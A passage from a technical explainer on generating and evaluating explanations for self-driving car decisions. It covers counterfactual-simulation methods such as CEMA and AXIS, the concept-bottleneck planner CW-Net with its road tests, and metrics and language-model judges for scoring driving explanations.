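ΔR = E[R | manoeuvres chosen] − E[R | going straight]

and names the rewards that differ most. A fixed grammar puts the result into a sentence of the form "If ego had … then it would have … because …".

In one simulated scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the ego vehicle and slowed down to turn right, and the ego changed lanes. XAVI explained that going straight would probably have been slower because the other vehicle was likely to move right and exit. It did worse at a junction where the ego needed to turn right. In one sentence, it explained that the ego would have missed its goal if it had turned left, because another vehicle was turning left. But the ego would have missed its goal anyway by going the wrong way. XAVI chooses which vehicle to mention by how much that vehicle influenced the planner's choice of manoeuvre,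 and the vehicle may not have caused the outcome described in the sentence.

### How CEMA finds a cause

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, which needs only a probabilistic model that can simulate how the scene unfolds, not a network of causes. In the paper's tests, that model came from IGP2.

The process starts with a question such as "Why did you change lanes?" The researchers coded each question by hand as a query that specifies the vehicle, the action and the tense. CEMA then rolls the recorded scene back to a moment before the ego vehicle committed to the action and simulates K = 100 futures from there. The other vehicles' destinations and trajectories vary from run to run according to the model's predictions, and the ego vehicle responds. For each run, CEMA records what every vehicle did, the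 ego vehicle's rewards r, and whether the queried action occurred (y = 1) or not (y = 0).

It uses these runs to produce two kinds of explanation. A mechanistic explanation names what other vehicles did. CEMA describes their behaviour with yes-or-no features f_i, such as "vehicle 1 decelerates" or "vehicle 1 is slower than the ego", and fits a logistic regression:

P(y = 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b − Σ_i w_i f_i))

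A large positive weight w_i means that the action tends to occur when feature i is present. CEMA computes the weights separately for the periods before and after the action begins, because the same behaviour can encourage a lane change at one moment and discourage it at another. The ranking follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick the factors that most often accompany the outcome.

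A teleological explanation names the car's goal. For this, CEMA compares average rewards:

E[r | y = 1] − E[r | y = 0]

The rewards cover travel time, collisions, acceleration and reaching the destination. A rule-based program called SimpleNLG then turns the top-ranked items into a sentence. Gyevnar and colleagues avoided neural text generators partly because their output can include fabricated information.

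In the scenario above, CEMA explained the lane change by its goal, which was to shorten the trip, and by its mechanism, which was that vehicle 1 would be slower. In response to a follow-up question, it explained that vehicle 1 would be slower because it would decelerate and turn right. To answer a "why not" question, CEMA compares the runs with the alternative action to the runs with what the car actually did.

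### A red light in 100 simulated runs

CEMA's published features describe only vehicles. Suppose a developer adds traffic lights and pedestrians, and a passenger asks why the car stopped. These counts are invented:

| Conditions in the run | Runs | Runs in which the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Red light and pedestrian | 12 | 12 |
| Red light only | 48 | 48 |
| Pedestrian only | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 32 | 2 |

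The car stops in all 60 runs with a red light and in 10 of the 40 without one, so the light raises the stopping rate by 75 percentage points. It stops in all 20 runs with a pedestrian and in 50 of the 80 without one, a rise of 37.5 points. Both factors get credit, even if both were present in the real event, because some runs contain only one of them. A system that names only the factor with the larger effect would produce "Stopping because the light is red".

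Yet this planner treats the light and the pedestrian identically, since either one always makes it stop. The light scores higher only because the forward model produced more runs with only a red light than with only a pedestrian. Swapping the counts in the two middle rows, to 8 runs for the light alone and 48 for the pedestrian alone, would swap the scores without any change to the planner. CEMA's regression fits all the factors together, so it should depend less on these frequencies than simple subtraction does, but it still can't estimate much about a factor that rarely appears.

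The explanation by goal has a different problem here. In all 30 runs without a stop, the light was green and nobody was crossing. Comparing average rewards would show that stopping lengthens the trip but would show no safety benefit, because the car never drove through a red light. A fair comparison needs runs in which the car fails to stop when it should, and a reward that corresponds to the real reason for stopping. A planner that stops because a fixed rule forbids crossing the line may have no such reward for CEMA to name.

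### Testing CEMA

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four scenarios: the lane change, an early right turn at a junction, entering a roundabout without giving way, and joining the back of a queue after an approaching car stopped to leave a gap. The causes it found agreed with explanations that the planner's developers had written. It still found the main causes when the researchers added vehicles, up to 20 in the lane-change scenario, where it had to choose among 180 features.

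They also reran the analysis with between 5 and 100 simulated futures. The ranking was already correct with few runs, and the scores became more decisive as the number grew. To imitate a less accurate forward model, they changed each predicted probability θ to

(θ + α) ÷ (1 + dα)

where d is the number of options and a larger α brings them closer to equal. With two possible destinations at 0.9 and 0.1, the highest setting, α = 31.62, gives about 0.51 and 0.49. The scores fluctuated but stayed around the same values. This is good evidence that CEMA can tolerate poor estimates of what other drivers will do, as long as the true behaviour is among the options. It doesn't test a model that omits an option altogether or gets the ego's own reactions wrong.

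In the study with people, 54 participants watched animations of the scenarios and wrote their own explanations. Another 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and the best of the human ones on a five-point scale. Overall, the difference was not statistically significant. Gyevnar and colleagues report that CEMA did significantly better when its explanations were not marked as coming from the car, but the coefficients in their appendix don't support this. For people with no experience of automated driving, the coefficients give average ratings of 3.31 for CEMA and 3.15 for humans when CEMA's explanations were marked, and 3.09 and 3.10 when they weren't. CEMA's explanations were therefore about as convincing as good human ones, and any advantage may have come from marking them as the car's.

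Participants who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations gave ratings about 0.11 points higher than those who answered beforehand. The higher-rating group had read both kinds of explanation, so the difference isn't evidence for CEMA in particular.

### A language model that queries the simulator

CEMA runs a fixed set of simulations and fills in simple sentences. In AXIS, a language model decides what to simulate and writes the explanation. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) introduced AXIS in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. They note that CEMA needs a probabilistic model, which is not always easy to provide. AXIS needs a simulator in which it can override a vehicle's actions.

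The language model receives a text description of the scene and the user's question, and can then use four commands. ADD puts in another vehicle, REMOVE takes one out, WHATIF makes a vehicle do something different from a chosen time, and WHAT looks up what a vehicle was doing. The model drafts an explanation after each simulation, and can continue for up to ten rounds. In the lane-change scenario, DeepSeek-R1 chose but-for tests and reported that the ego stayed in its lane when vehicle 1 didn't cut in, and that removing vehicle 1 also made the lane change unnecessary.

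The researchers tested five language models on 22 questions about ten scenarios, some with hidden vehicles or irrational drivers. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations. It rated their correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's account, and used them to predict the car's goal and next action from four options. Each cell in the table gives the score without AXIS, then with it.

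| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but the evaluator became worse at predicting the next action for three of the five. With no explanation, it predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions correctly. The percentages have standard errors of about ten points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours AXIS, because its results come from the round whose explanation the evaluator had scored highest for correctness and user preference, while the language model alone had no choice of rounds.

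With AXIS, the language model that writes the explanation can also misuse the evidence again, a problem that CEMA's sentence rules avoid. In later rounds, Llama sometimes removed an unrelated vehicle and then based its explanation only on that result. An engineer can still check a claim such as "without vehicle 1 the car would have stayed in its lane" against the simulator's log, but couldn't do so with a reasoning trace alone.

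### Causes of a neural controller's crashes

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) apply the theory of actual causes directly to neural driving controllers in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*. Their simulated car steers around obstacles and sometimes crashes. They treat the controller as a black box, remove obstacles from the scene, and rerun the simulation to see whether the same crash happens. They look for a sufficient explanation, meaning a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone.

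*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) adds the necessary explanation, a smallest set of causes whose removal prevents the crash. In one of its scenes, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause the crash, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore didn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together did. At the junction with a pedestrian, the red light and the pedestrian are each a sufficient explanation of the stop, and the only necessary explanation contains both. An engineer can reproduce the stop with either one but has to remove both to get the car to move.

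The number of possible sets doubles with each added object, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. To reduce the work, Yaacov and colleagues first test random removals and rank obstacles by responsibility. An obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains it, so the light and the pedestrian would each score ½. On one short, narrow track, trying sets in order of size took 442 simulation runs with 15 obstacles and 2,816 with 19. The ranking cut these to 161 (64% fewer) and 2,076 (26% fewer).

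Removing an object is also a drastic change. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) consider how large a change would be needed to avoid a failure. This matters on the road, where moving a parked car by half a metre may be enough.

### Which planner does the answer describe?

Sampling takes less computation than checking every combination, but it can miss rare events. If a forward model puts a pedestrian in 1% of futures, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will contain none, and CEMA would then have no evidence about pedestrians. Halving the statistical error in a stopping rate also takes four times as many runs. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, estimate graded causes by sampling and concede that, at worst, finding a rare dependency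 this way takes as much computation as exhaustive search.

They also warn against relying on correlation. In their example, a bank rejects all women without looking at their credit scores, yet common attribution tools split the blame for the rejection of a woman with bad credit about equally between her gender and her credit. CEMA faces a similar risk when it varies many things at once. If the car in the next lane also stops for red lights, its braking will accompany the ego's stop in many runs. The regression can separate the effect of the light from that of the other car's braking only if some runs contain one without the other and the light is among its features. Urbaniak and colleagues hold selected variables at their actual values, as Halpern does, to exclude causes that played no part in the event.

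A developer could avoid simulation by asking the driving model itself the counterfactual question. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests vision-language-action models this way. One item asks whether the car could have kept going without steering if a parked truck had drifted half a lane towards it. The model must answer yes or no and give a new trajectory. But it answers from a description of the change, while its camera images still show the truck in its original position. Its answer is a prediction of what it would do, and that prediction could be wrong.

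Simulation runs the planner in the changed scene, but the result applies to the simulator's versions of the planner and the scene. This was a small problem for CEMA, since IGP2 was both the planner and the source of the forward model. An end-to-end network needs camera images, so the simulator has to draw the red light, and the network may respond differently to a drawn light than to a real one. If a developer uses a smaller, faster planner to make hundreds of runs practical, "the red light caused the stop" is a finding about that substitute planner. One basic check is to rerun the recorded scene unchanged. If the simulated car doesn't stop where the real one did, its behaviour at a green light is poor evidence of why the real one stopped.

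## Can a planner be built to decide through the reasons it reports?

A planner built with a concept bottleneck first scores a list of concepts that people have named, such as "red light" or "pedestrian crossing", and then computes its decision from those scores alone. The scores also serve as the explanation, so the planner doesn't need to rerun a scene in a simulator to find out what caused a decision, as CEMA does.

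Suppose, with invented numbers, that a braking network scores three concepts between 0 and 1 and computes

p(brake) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(3 − 6(c_red + c_pedestrian + c_vehicle)))

At an empty junction with a red light, the scores might be 0.97, 0.02 and 0.05, which gives a braking probability of 0.96. If an engineer sets c_red to 0 and leaves the other two scores alone, the probability falls to 0.07. The engineer can test how the decision depends on the stated reason without editing an image or running a simulator.

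But the list has to contain everything the decision needs. Like a one-sentence reason, these three scores leave out the distance to the stop line.

### Reasons predicted next to the action

Xu and colleagues' 2020 work on BDD-OIA, the dataset with 21 explanation templates, is a forerunner of this approach in driving. The labels for each scene mark which of four actions are possible (moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning left, turning right) and which of the 21 reasons apply. The network picks out objects that could call for an action, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian, and combines their features with features of the whole scene. From the result, h, it predicts actions and reasons together, and training minimises

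L = L_action + λ L_reasons

where λ sets how much the reasons count. Xu and colleagues found that having to predict reasons made the network better at recognising the relevant objects, and so better at predicting actions.

Joint prediction is still weaker than a bottleneck as an explanation. It computes the action, A(h), and the list of reasons, E(h), separately from the same features h. If an engineer sets the reason "traffic light is red" to zero, the predicted action stays the same, because A does not take the list as input. In a bottleneck, the action is A(C(h)), where C computes the concept scores, so a feature can affect the action only by changing a score.

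### How CW-Net chooses a path

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a bottleneck to an already trained planner and let it drive a real car. The team, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, calls the design a Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026, and the studies with people in that version differ from those in the 2024 preprint.

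The original planner doesn't receive camera images. Perception software supplies a symbolic description of the scene, s, which covers the car, other road users, the map and the route. The planner then works in four steps:

1. A trajectory generator G proposes candidate trajectories τ_1, …, τ_k. The preprint's planner has 146 of them.
2. A scene encoder H condenses s into a vector h.
3. A second encoder E combines h with each candidate to give a vector z_i = E(h, τ_i).
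4. A reward layer R turns each z_i into a number r_i, which is higher the more the candidate resembles human driving.

The car follows the candidate with the highest reward. The team used inverse reinforcement learning to train this planner on 80 hours of expert driving. This method infers from people's behaviour which reward they seem to be pursuing.

CW-Net replaces only the last step. A concept classifier C turns each z_i into a set of concept scores, and a new reward layer R′ computes the reward from them:

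r′_i = R′(C(z_i))

The concepts are types of driving scenario, including "Approaching stopped vehicle", "Close to another vehicle" and "Close to cyclist". A dashboard shows the chosen trajectory's scores as percentages.

G, H and E stay frozen during training, so only C and R′ learn. C learns from scenario labels. R′ learns to make the same choices as the original planner, using a cross-entropy loss. If m is the candidate that the original planner chose, this loss has the standard form

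L_drive = −log [ exp(r′_m) ÷ Σ_j exp(r′_j) ]

If three candidates have rewards of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the loss is 0.24 when the original planner chose the first and 3.24 when it chose the third. CW-Net therefore learns to imitate the original planner, including its mistakes.

Choosing among ready-made trajectories solves the problem of the missing distance. Each candidate already specifies where and how hard the car brakes, so the concept scores only have to rank the candidates. Here is how that could work at a red light, with an invented pair of concepts and an invented reward of 3 × "red light" + 1 × "clear road":

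| Candidate | "Red light" score | "Clear road" score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the line | 0.95 | 0.20 | 3.05 |
| Roll slowly over the line | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Keep driving | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

Suppose a car stops and its dashboard shows "red light 95%". An engineer then gives all three candidate actions the same red-light score, and "keep driving" wins because it has a higher score for a clear road. This is good evidence that the red-light score made the car stop. The displayed 95% alone would not show this, because a score affects the choice only if it differs between candidates.

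### Driving as before

Kenny and colleagues first tested the original planner in simulation on nuPlan, a large public planning benchmark. The planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. Adding CW-Net changed every driving measure by less than 1%.

So the bottleneck didn't make this planner drive worse, which is a common worry about such designs. But the comparison is with a planner that had known faults. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account of the project, describes that planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". The team wanted gaps that the explanations could reveal.

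### What does a unit called "stopped vehicle" respond to?

The concept scores were much less accurate than the driving. On held-out data, the preprint reports a mean accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. Precision is the share of a concept's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of its real occurrences that the classifier detects. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

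The reported F1 is 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Calculating F1 from the averaged precision and recall would give 0.35, so the reported figure is probably an average of the F1 scores for the individual concepts. In 1,000 scenes, 100 of which have a stopped vehicle ahead, a classifier with this precision and recall would correctly flag 77 of the 100 and raise about 258 false alarms.

These figures come from the preprint. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples, and says the dataset's size made the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published supplementary results still show classification errors.

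This matters for the team's main claim, that the explanations are causally faithful. Kenny told MIT News that this property "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The design does guarantee that the reward depends only on the scores, but not that the scores mean what their labels suggest. If someone swapped the labels "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle" on the dashboard, the car would follow the same trajectories, and the displayed scores would still determine them. Only the classifier's accuracy connects a score to its label, and in the preprint that connection is weak.

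Kenny and colleagues reply that an explanation can be wrong about the road and still be faithful to the planner. If the planner wrongly detects a stopped vehicle and brakes, "approaching stopped vehicle" is the real reason for braking. This is a fair answer when the unit represents stopped vehicles and has made an error. But if the unit has learned to respond to something else that often accompanied stopped vehicles in the training data, such as a narrow lane or a row of parked cars, the explanation would be wrong about the planner as well as the road.

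The researchers acknowledge part of this in the preprint. CW-Net can report that a scene resembles training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not what makes it similar. The team's earlier method, PW-Net, compared the current situation with specific past examples, called prototypes. The researchers suggest combining the two methods so that an engineer could look at the examples the planner matched and see what they had in common.

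### Information hidden in the scores

A concept score can also carry information beyond what its label describes, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a classifier gives "red light" a score of 0.91 when the road to the light is empty and 0.94 when a queue is waiting there. A passenger would read both scores as "red light", but the reward layer could learn to favour earlier braking at 0.94. It would then be responding to the queue, even though the score is labelled "red light".

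Joint training can encourage this leakage because it uses errors in the driving decision to update the classifier as well as the reward layer. This can push the classifier to encode in its scores any information that helps pick the right trajectory, as long as the scores still fit the labels reasonably well. Even a classifier trained only on labels may leak information, because its confidence varies with features of the scene that the labels leave out.

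CW-Net's structure makes some leakage hard to avoid. Its labels are types of scenario, and all 146 candidate trajectories at a given moment belong to the same scenario. A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would give every candidate the same scores and therefore the same reward, so the planner would have no basis for choosing. But CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner, so its scores must also reflect differences between the trajectories. In the red-light table, for example, the light is red in all three rows, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.40 comes from the path the car would take.

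Some of this may be harmless, since "close to another vehicle" could reasonably score higher for a path that passes nearer to a parked car. But a driver who sees 95% beside "red light" will probably take it as the planner's confidence that the light is red, even though the number may partly measure how much the chosen path looks like stopping. Similarly, a high "approaching stopped vehicle" score just before the car brakes may partly reflect the braking trajectory itself.

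Developers could reduce leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer. But many of the 146 candidate trajectories would then tie, and the planner would probably drive worse. CW-Net's success in matching the original planner may therefore depend partly on the extra information in its scores.

### Three surprises on the test track

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a Motional car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher on board. In three situations, the driver misunderstood what the planner was doing, and the concept display suggested a different interpretation.

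In one test, the car kept stopping shortly before a pickup and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and vehicles were parked nearby. The driver steered the car away from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The probability fell, and the car moved off. The researchers also fitted this probability against speed across all their tests and found that the fit's intercept accurately predicted when the car stopped and started.

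This is useful evidence about the car but not about the bottleneck, because the variant of CW-Net used for this event ran the concept classifier in parallel with the decision. The classifier's scores did not feed into the decision, so the display, like the reasons in BDD-OIA, showed an output produced alongside it. Moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else in the scene, not just its distance from the parked vehicles.

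At another spot, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, with no vehicle there. When the team removed the cone and repeated the run, the car stopped in the same place. To compare the two runs, the researchers stretched the recordings in time until they lined up, then measured the distance between the curves. The distance was 1.12 for the concept's probability and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. Across the tests, spikes above 50% in this concept's probability also coincided with drops in speed.

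Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, but not that the planner had detected a phantom vehicle, because an unknown feature of that location could have caused both the stop and the high score. The bottleneck allows a more direct test, in which an engineer changes the score instead of the scene. The engineer could hold the "approaching stopped vehicle" score at the same low value for every candidate and see whether the planner still chose to stop. The display was still useful in practice because it gave the engineers a better hypothesis than the driver's. According to Tomov, it helped the researchers resolve the fault.

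In the remaining situation, a cyclist was crossing, swaying or stationary, depending on the run. The car stopped safely every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the driver became aware of this, they began to engage self-driving from lower speeds.

A later investigation supported the driver's caution. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. Separate rule-based safety software overruled the planner and stopped the car. The Rundown points out that the investigation found the cause. MIT News goes too far in crediting CW-Net's explanations with revealing all this, because a score below 1% was compatible with several faults, including a bad classifier in a planner that reacted to the cyclist through some other concept.

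The low score could even have led engineers to try the wrong fix. The preprint's conclusion suggests that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that the loss function didn't suit such a rare concept. Adding more examples with cyclists or changing the loss function wouldn't help much while the planner's input leaves cyclists out. A unit trained to recognise cyclists from that input can learn only from whatever tends to appear alongside them.

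### The parts of the car that the concepts leave out

Tomov writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." The cyclist test is a counterexample, because the rule-based backup software triggered the braking and no concept in CW-Net represents that software. A passenger in that car could not have learned from the display why it had stopped. A complete explanation would have to include the backup software, for instance through a dashboard message whenever it overrides the planner.

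The concepts also explain only the choice among candidate trajectories. If the trajectory generator produces no path that stops before the line, the reward layer has to pick one that crosses it, and the display will show the concepts for that path. In practice, Kenny and colleagues traced a fourth road event, which they omitted from their main results, to the trajectory generator. The concepts don't explain perception either. If the perception system misclassifies a red light as green, the concept scores will reflect a green light without revealing the error.

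Within these limits, the bottleneck offers more than a written reason from a vision-language-action model. Such a model can take the colour of the light from the image whatever its text contains, while CW-Net has no path that bypasses its scores. The evidence so far comes from a planner with symbolic inputs and a fixed set of candidates. According to The Rundown, the project's page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested on one type of planner and a limited range of scenarios. An end-to-end network that produces a single trajectory directly from images would be harder to convert, because its concepts would have to supply the distances and speeds that CW-Net gets from its candidates.

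### Did the display help people predict the car?

For the 2024 preprint, 120 people took part in an online study that recreated the three road situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones, so that both had a similar amount to read. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea, for example that the cone had made the car stop. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

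That is a very large effect, but the question was an easy test of CW-Net. A person who has just read that the car was "approaching stopped vehicle" will naturally put less blame on the cone. A false explanation that named some other cause might have lowered the ratings just as much, and no group in the study received one. The study shows that the explanations changed people's minds, but the evidence that they changed them in the right direction comes from the road tests.

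The version in *Nature* reports different studies from the preprint, which The Rundown summarises. One had nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. Another, on situational awareness, analysed data from 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The explanations improved people's predictions of the vehicle's behaviour, including during surprising events. This is a better test than the preprint's because a prediction can turn out to be wrong and the comparison group also received real information about the car.

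The team recorded the driving scenes on Las Vegas roads while a person drove the car. CW-Net's concepts therefore did not produce the movements in those recordings, and the participants were not responsible for a moving vehicle. Whether the display prevents crashes is still unknown. According to the project's page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production display would have to avoid distracting them. Even in the cyclist tests, an experienced safety driver grew more cautious only gradually, over repeated runs at the same hazard.

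## How is the quality of an explanation scored?

CW-Net's developers could count how often its "approaching stopped vehicle" score was right, because each concept has a fixed label. Sentences are harder to grade because different words can give the same reason, as in "the light is red" and "we have a red signal", and changing a single word can make a reason false. Researchers either count the words a generated sentence shares with one a person wrote, or have a language model grade it.

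### Counting shared words

The person's sentence is the reference, and BDD-X has supplied many of them. BLEU, a score from machine translation, looks for matching runs of one to four words. Let p_n be the share of the generated sentence's n-word runs that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = B × (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the generated sentence is shorter than the reference, in which case it is lower.

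Suppose the reference is "the car stops because the light is red" and a system generates "the car stops because the light is green". Seven of the eight words match, as do six of the seven pairs of neighbouring words, five of the six runs of three and four of the five runs of four. The geometric mean of these four fractions gives the false sentence a BLEU score of 0.84 out of 1. "It is braking for a red signal" gives the correct reason but shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference, so it scores 0, or close to 0 with software that smooths out zeros.

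METEOR also takes account of how much of the reference the generated sentence covers, and it can accept synonyms and different forms of a word. Its original version computes

F = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

where P is the matched share of the generated sentence and R the matched share of the reference, and then subtracts a little if the matches are scattered. In the example P and R are both 7/8, and "green" scores 0.87.

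CIDEr gives each run of words ω a weight,

(share of the sentence's runs that are ω) × log(N ÷ n_ω)

where N is the number of clips in the dataset and n_ω is the number whose references contain ω. It then measures how similar the two sentences' weights are. "The" counts for almost nothing and "red" for more, which ought to help. But the false sentence still shares longer, rarer runs such as "because the light is" with the reference.

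Word-overlap scores also rise when a model picks up a dataset's style. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested the DriveLM model on questions from the dataset it was trained on. It scored well above the other models on ROUGE-L, another word-overlap measure, but below GPT-4o when a language model graded the answers. They conclude that the DriveLM model had mainly learned the answer template.

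### A judge trained on driving answers

Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LingoQA*, built a question-answering dataset at Wayve with 28,000 short driving clips and about 420,000 question-and-answer pairs. Its test set has 500 questions about 100 clips, each with two human answers. To mark a model's answers, the team trained a small language model called Lingo-Judge. It receives the question, one human answer and the model's answer, and outputs the probability F that the model's answer is correct. The final score uses whichever human answer gives the better result:

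S = max( F(answer, reference 1), F(answer, reference 2) )

The table gives four of the team's examples, with the last pair shortened.

| Model's answer | Human answer | CIDEr | GPT-4 grade, 0 to 5 | Lingo-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traffic lights are showing red. | The traffic lights are showing green | 329 | 0 | 0.05 |
| I am stopping because the traffic lights to go straight are red. | Stop, red light | 19 | 5 | 0.95 |
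| There are no cars driving in my direction. | None | 0.1 | 4 | 0.96 |
| No need to accelerate, as I am already at the speed limit | No, a vehicle ahead is stopping | 178 | 3 | 0.31 |

CIDEr scores an answer with the wrong colour about 17 times as high as a correct explanation for stopping. In the last row, the model's answer gives the right action but the wrong reason. Lingo-Judge rejects it, while GPT-4 gives it more than half marks. The team's prompt told GPT-4 to show empathy and award points for partly correct answers, so the instructions caused some of this leniency.

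Marcu and colleagues then compared each score with people's ratings of 17 sets of answers. Lingo-Judge's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.950 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. GPT-4's correlation was 0.941, and the three word-overlap scores had correlations between 0.835 and 0.876. Lingo-Judge marked the test set in about ten seconds, while GPT-4 took more than 13 minutes.

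With only 17 points, a 95% confidence interval around 0.950 runs from about 0.86 to 0.98, so the lead over GPT-4 means little. Two of the 17 sets came from groups of people, who answer these questions far better than the models did. A couple of points far from the rest can make a straight-line correlation look strong, which may partly explain why even BLEU reached 0.881 on that measure.

The correlations also describe averages over many answers. Lingo-Judge classified 95% of individual answers correctly in a held-out test, but its training questions came from the LingoQA test set, and the team does not expect it to generalise well to new questions. It also did worse on unfamiliar styles of answer. People scored the long, mostly wrong answers of the model FUYU at 18%, while Lingo-Judge scored them at 45%.

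Lingo-Judge scores answers without access to the video. In one case, the question was whether any vehicle had stopped at the zebra crossing, and the human answer was that there was no crossing. A model answered that no vehicles had stopped at the crossing, and Lingo-Judge gave this answer a 0.93 probability of being correct.

More worryingly, a language model that the team fine-tuned on the dataset without any images scored 38.8% with Lingo-Judge, so over a third of its answers passed. GPT-4V, which received the images, scored 59.6%, but the model without images beat it on BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr.

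### True-or-false questions for Alpamayo-R1's labels

NVIDIA had to check whether the causes given in its Chain of Causation labels were real. *Alpamayo-R1* rejects word-overlap scores for this because they capture only surface similarity, and warns that language models can hallucinate when they assess long chains of cause and effect. The team therefore had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions instead of giving an overall grade. The questions covered whether the driving decision was right, whether the causal factors were present, and whether the stated cause could account for the decision.

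The evaluation set had 2,000 samples. GPT-5's verdicts matched human evaluation 92% of the time. Structured traces scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on the causal relationship.

How good 92% is depends on how often the answer was "true". Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the people and GPT-5 each answered "true" half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.84, which is very good. If each answered "true" 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82% and κ only 0.56.

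The 132.8% is a relative gain. If the score is the percentage of "true" verdicts, which can't exceed 100%, the free-form traces must have scored below 43%, so they were a weak baseline. The questions also ask about an explicit decision and its causes, which the structured format requires and free-form writing doesn't. GPT-5, which does the scoring, was also among the models that wrote the automatic labels. If it tends to mistake a queue for the effect of a red light when labelling, it may do the same when scoring. The comparison with human evaluators is the main protection against this. The gain is large enough that some of it is probably real.

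Other driving benchmarks use language-model judges with different rubrics. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) has a judge score how well a trace agrees with a reference trace, from 0 to 5. *CausalDriveBench* averages the scores of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, whose composite scores correlate at 0.97. This agreement makes the scores repeatable, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

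Such biases exist, at least outside driving. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judge models and found that style had the largest effect, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Three of the five also preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 tended to prefer concise ones. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) tries to limit the influence of good writing by giving the judge the camera frames. Before each yes-or-no verdict, the judge must record a fact, such as whether every object the trace cites is clearly visible.

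### AlpaJudge, with and without a reference

In November 2026 NVIDIA released AlpaJudge, a model for grading driving explanations, in two versions. According to a Chinese trade-press article, 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声*, the reference-based version compares a generated explanation with a reference and receives no images. It suits clips that experts have already labelled, but it cannot detect an expert's mistake, such as writing "red light" when the light was green.

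The reference-free version gets images from the front wide-angle and telephoto cameras, the generated explanation, and a list of the car's basic manoeuvres before and after the moment in question. It marks five things: whether the explanation matches the action, whether the action is safe, whether the scene supports the explanation, whether anything important is missing, and whether the causes and effects are consistent. The first two form an action score and the other three make up the rest:

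Score = 0.6 × action + 0.4 × reasoning

Suppose a car brakes behind a queue at a green light, and its explanation reads "stopping because the light is red". The explanation gets the action right but the reason wrong. With invented marks of 1.0 for action and 0.3 for reasoning, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.72. An explanation that describes the scene perfectly but gets the manoeuvre wrong, with the marks reversed, scores 0.58. The weights therefore favour getting the action right over getting the reason right. The judge needs the car's next action as input, so it can't grade explanations live on the road.

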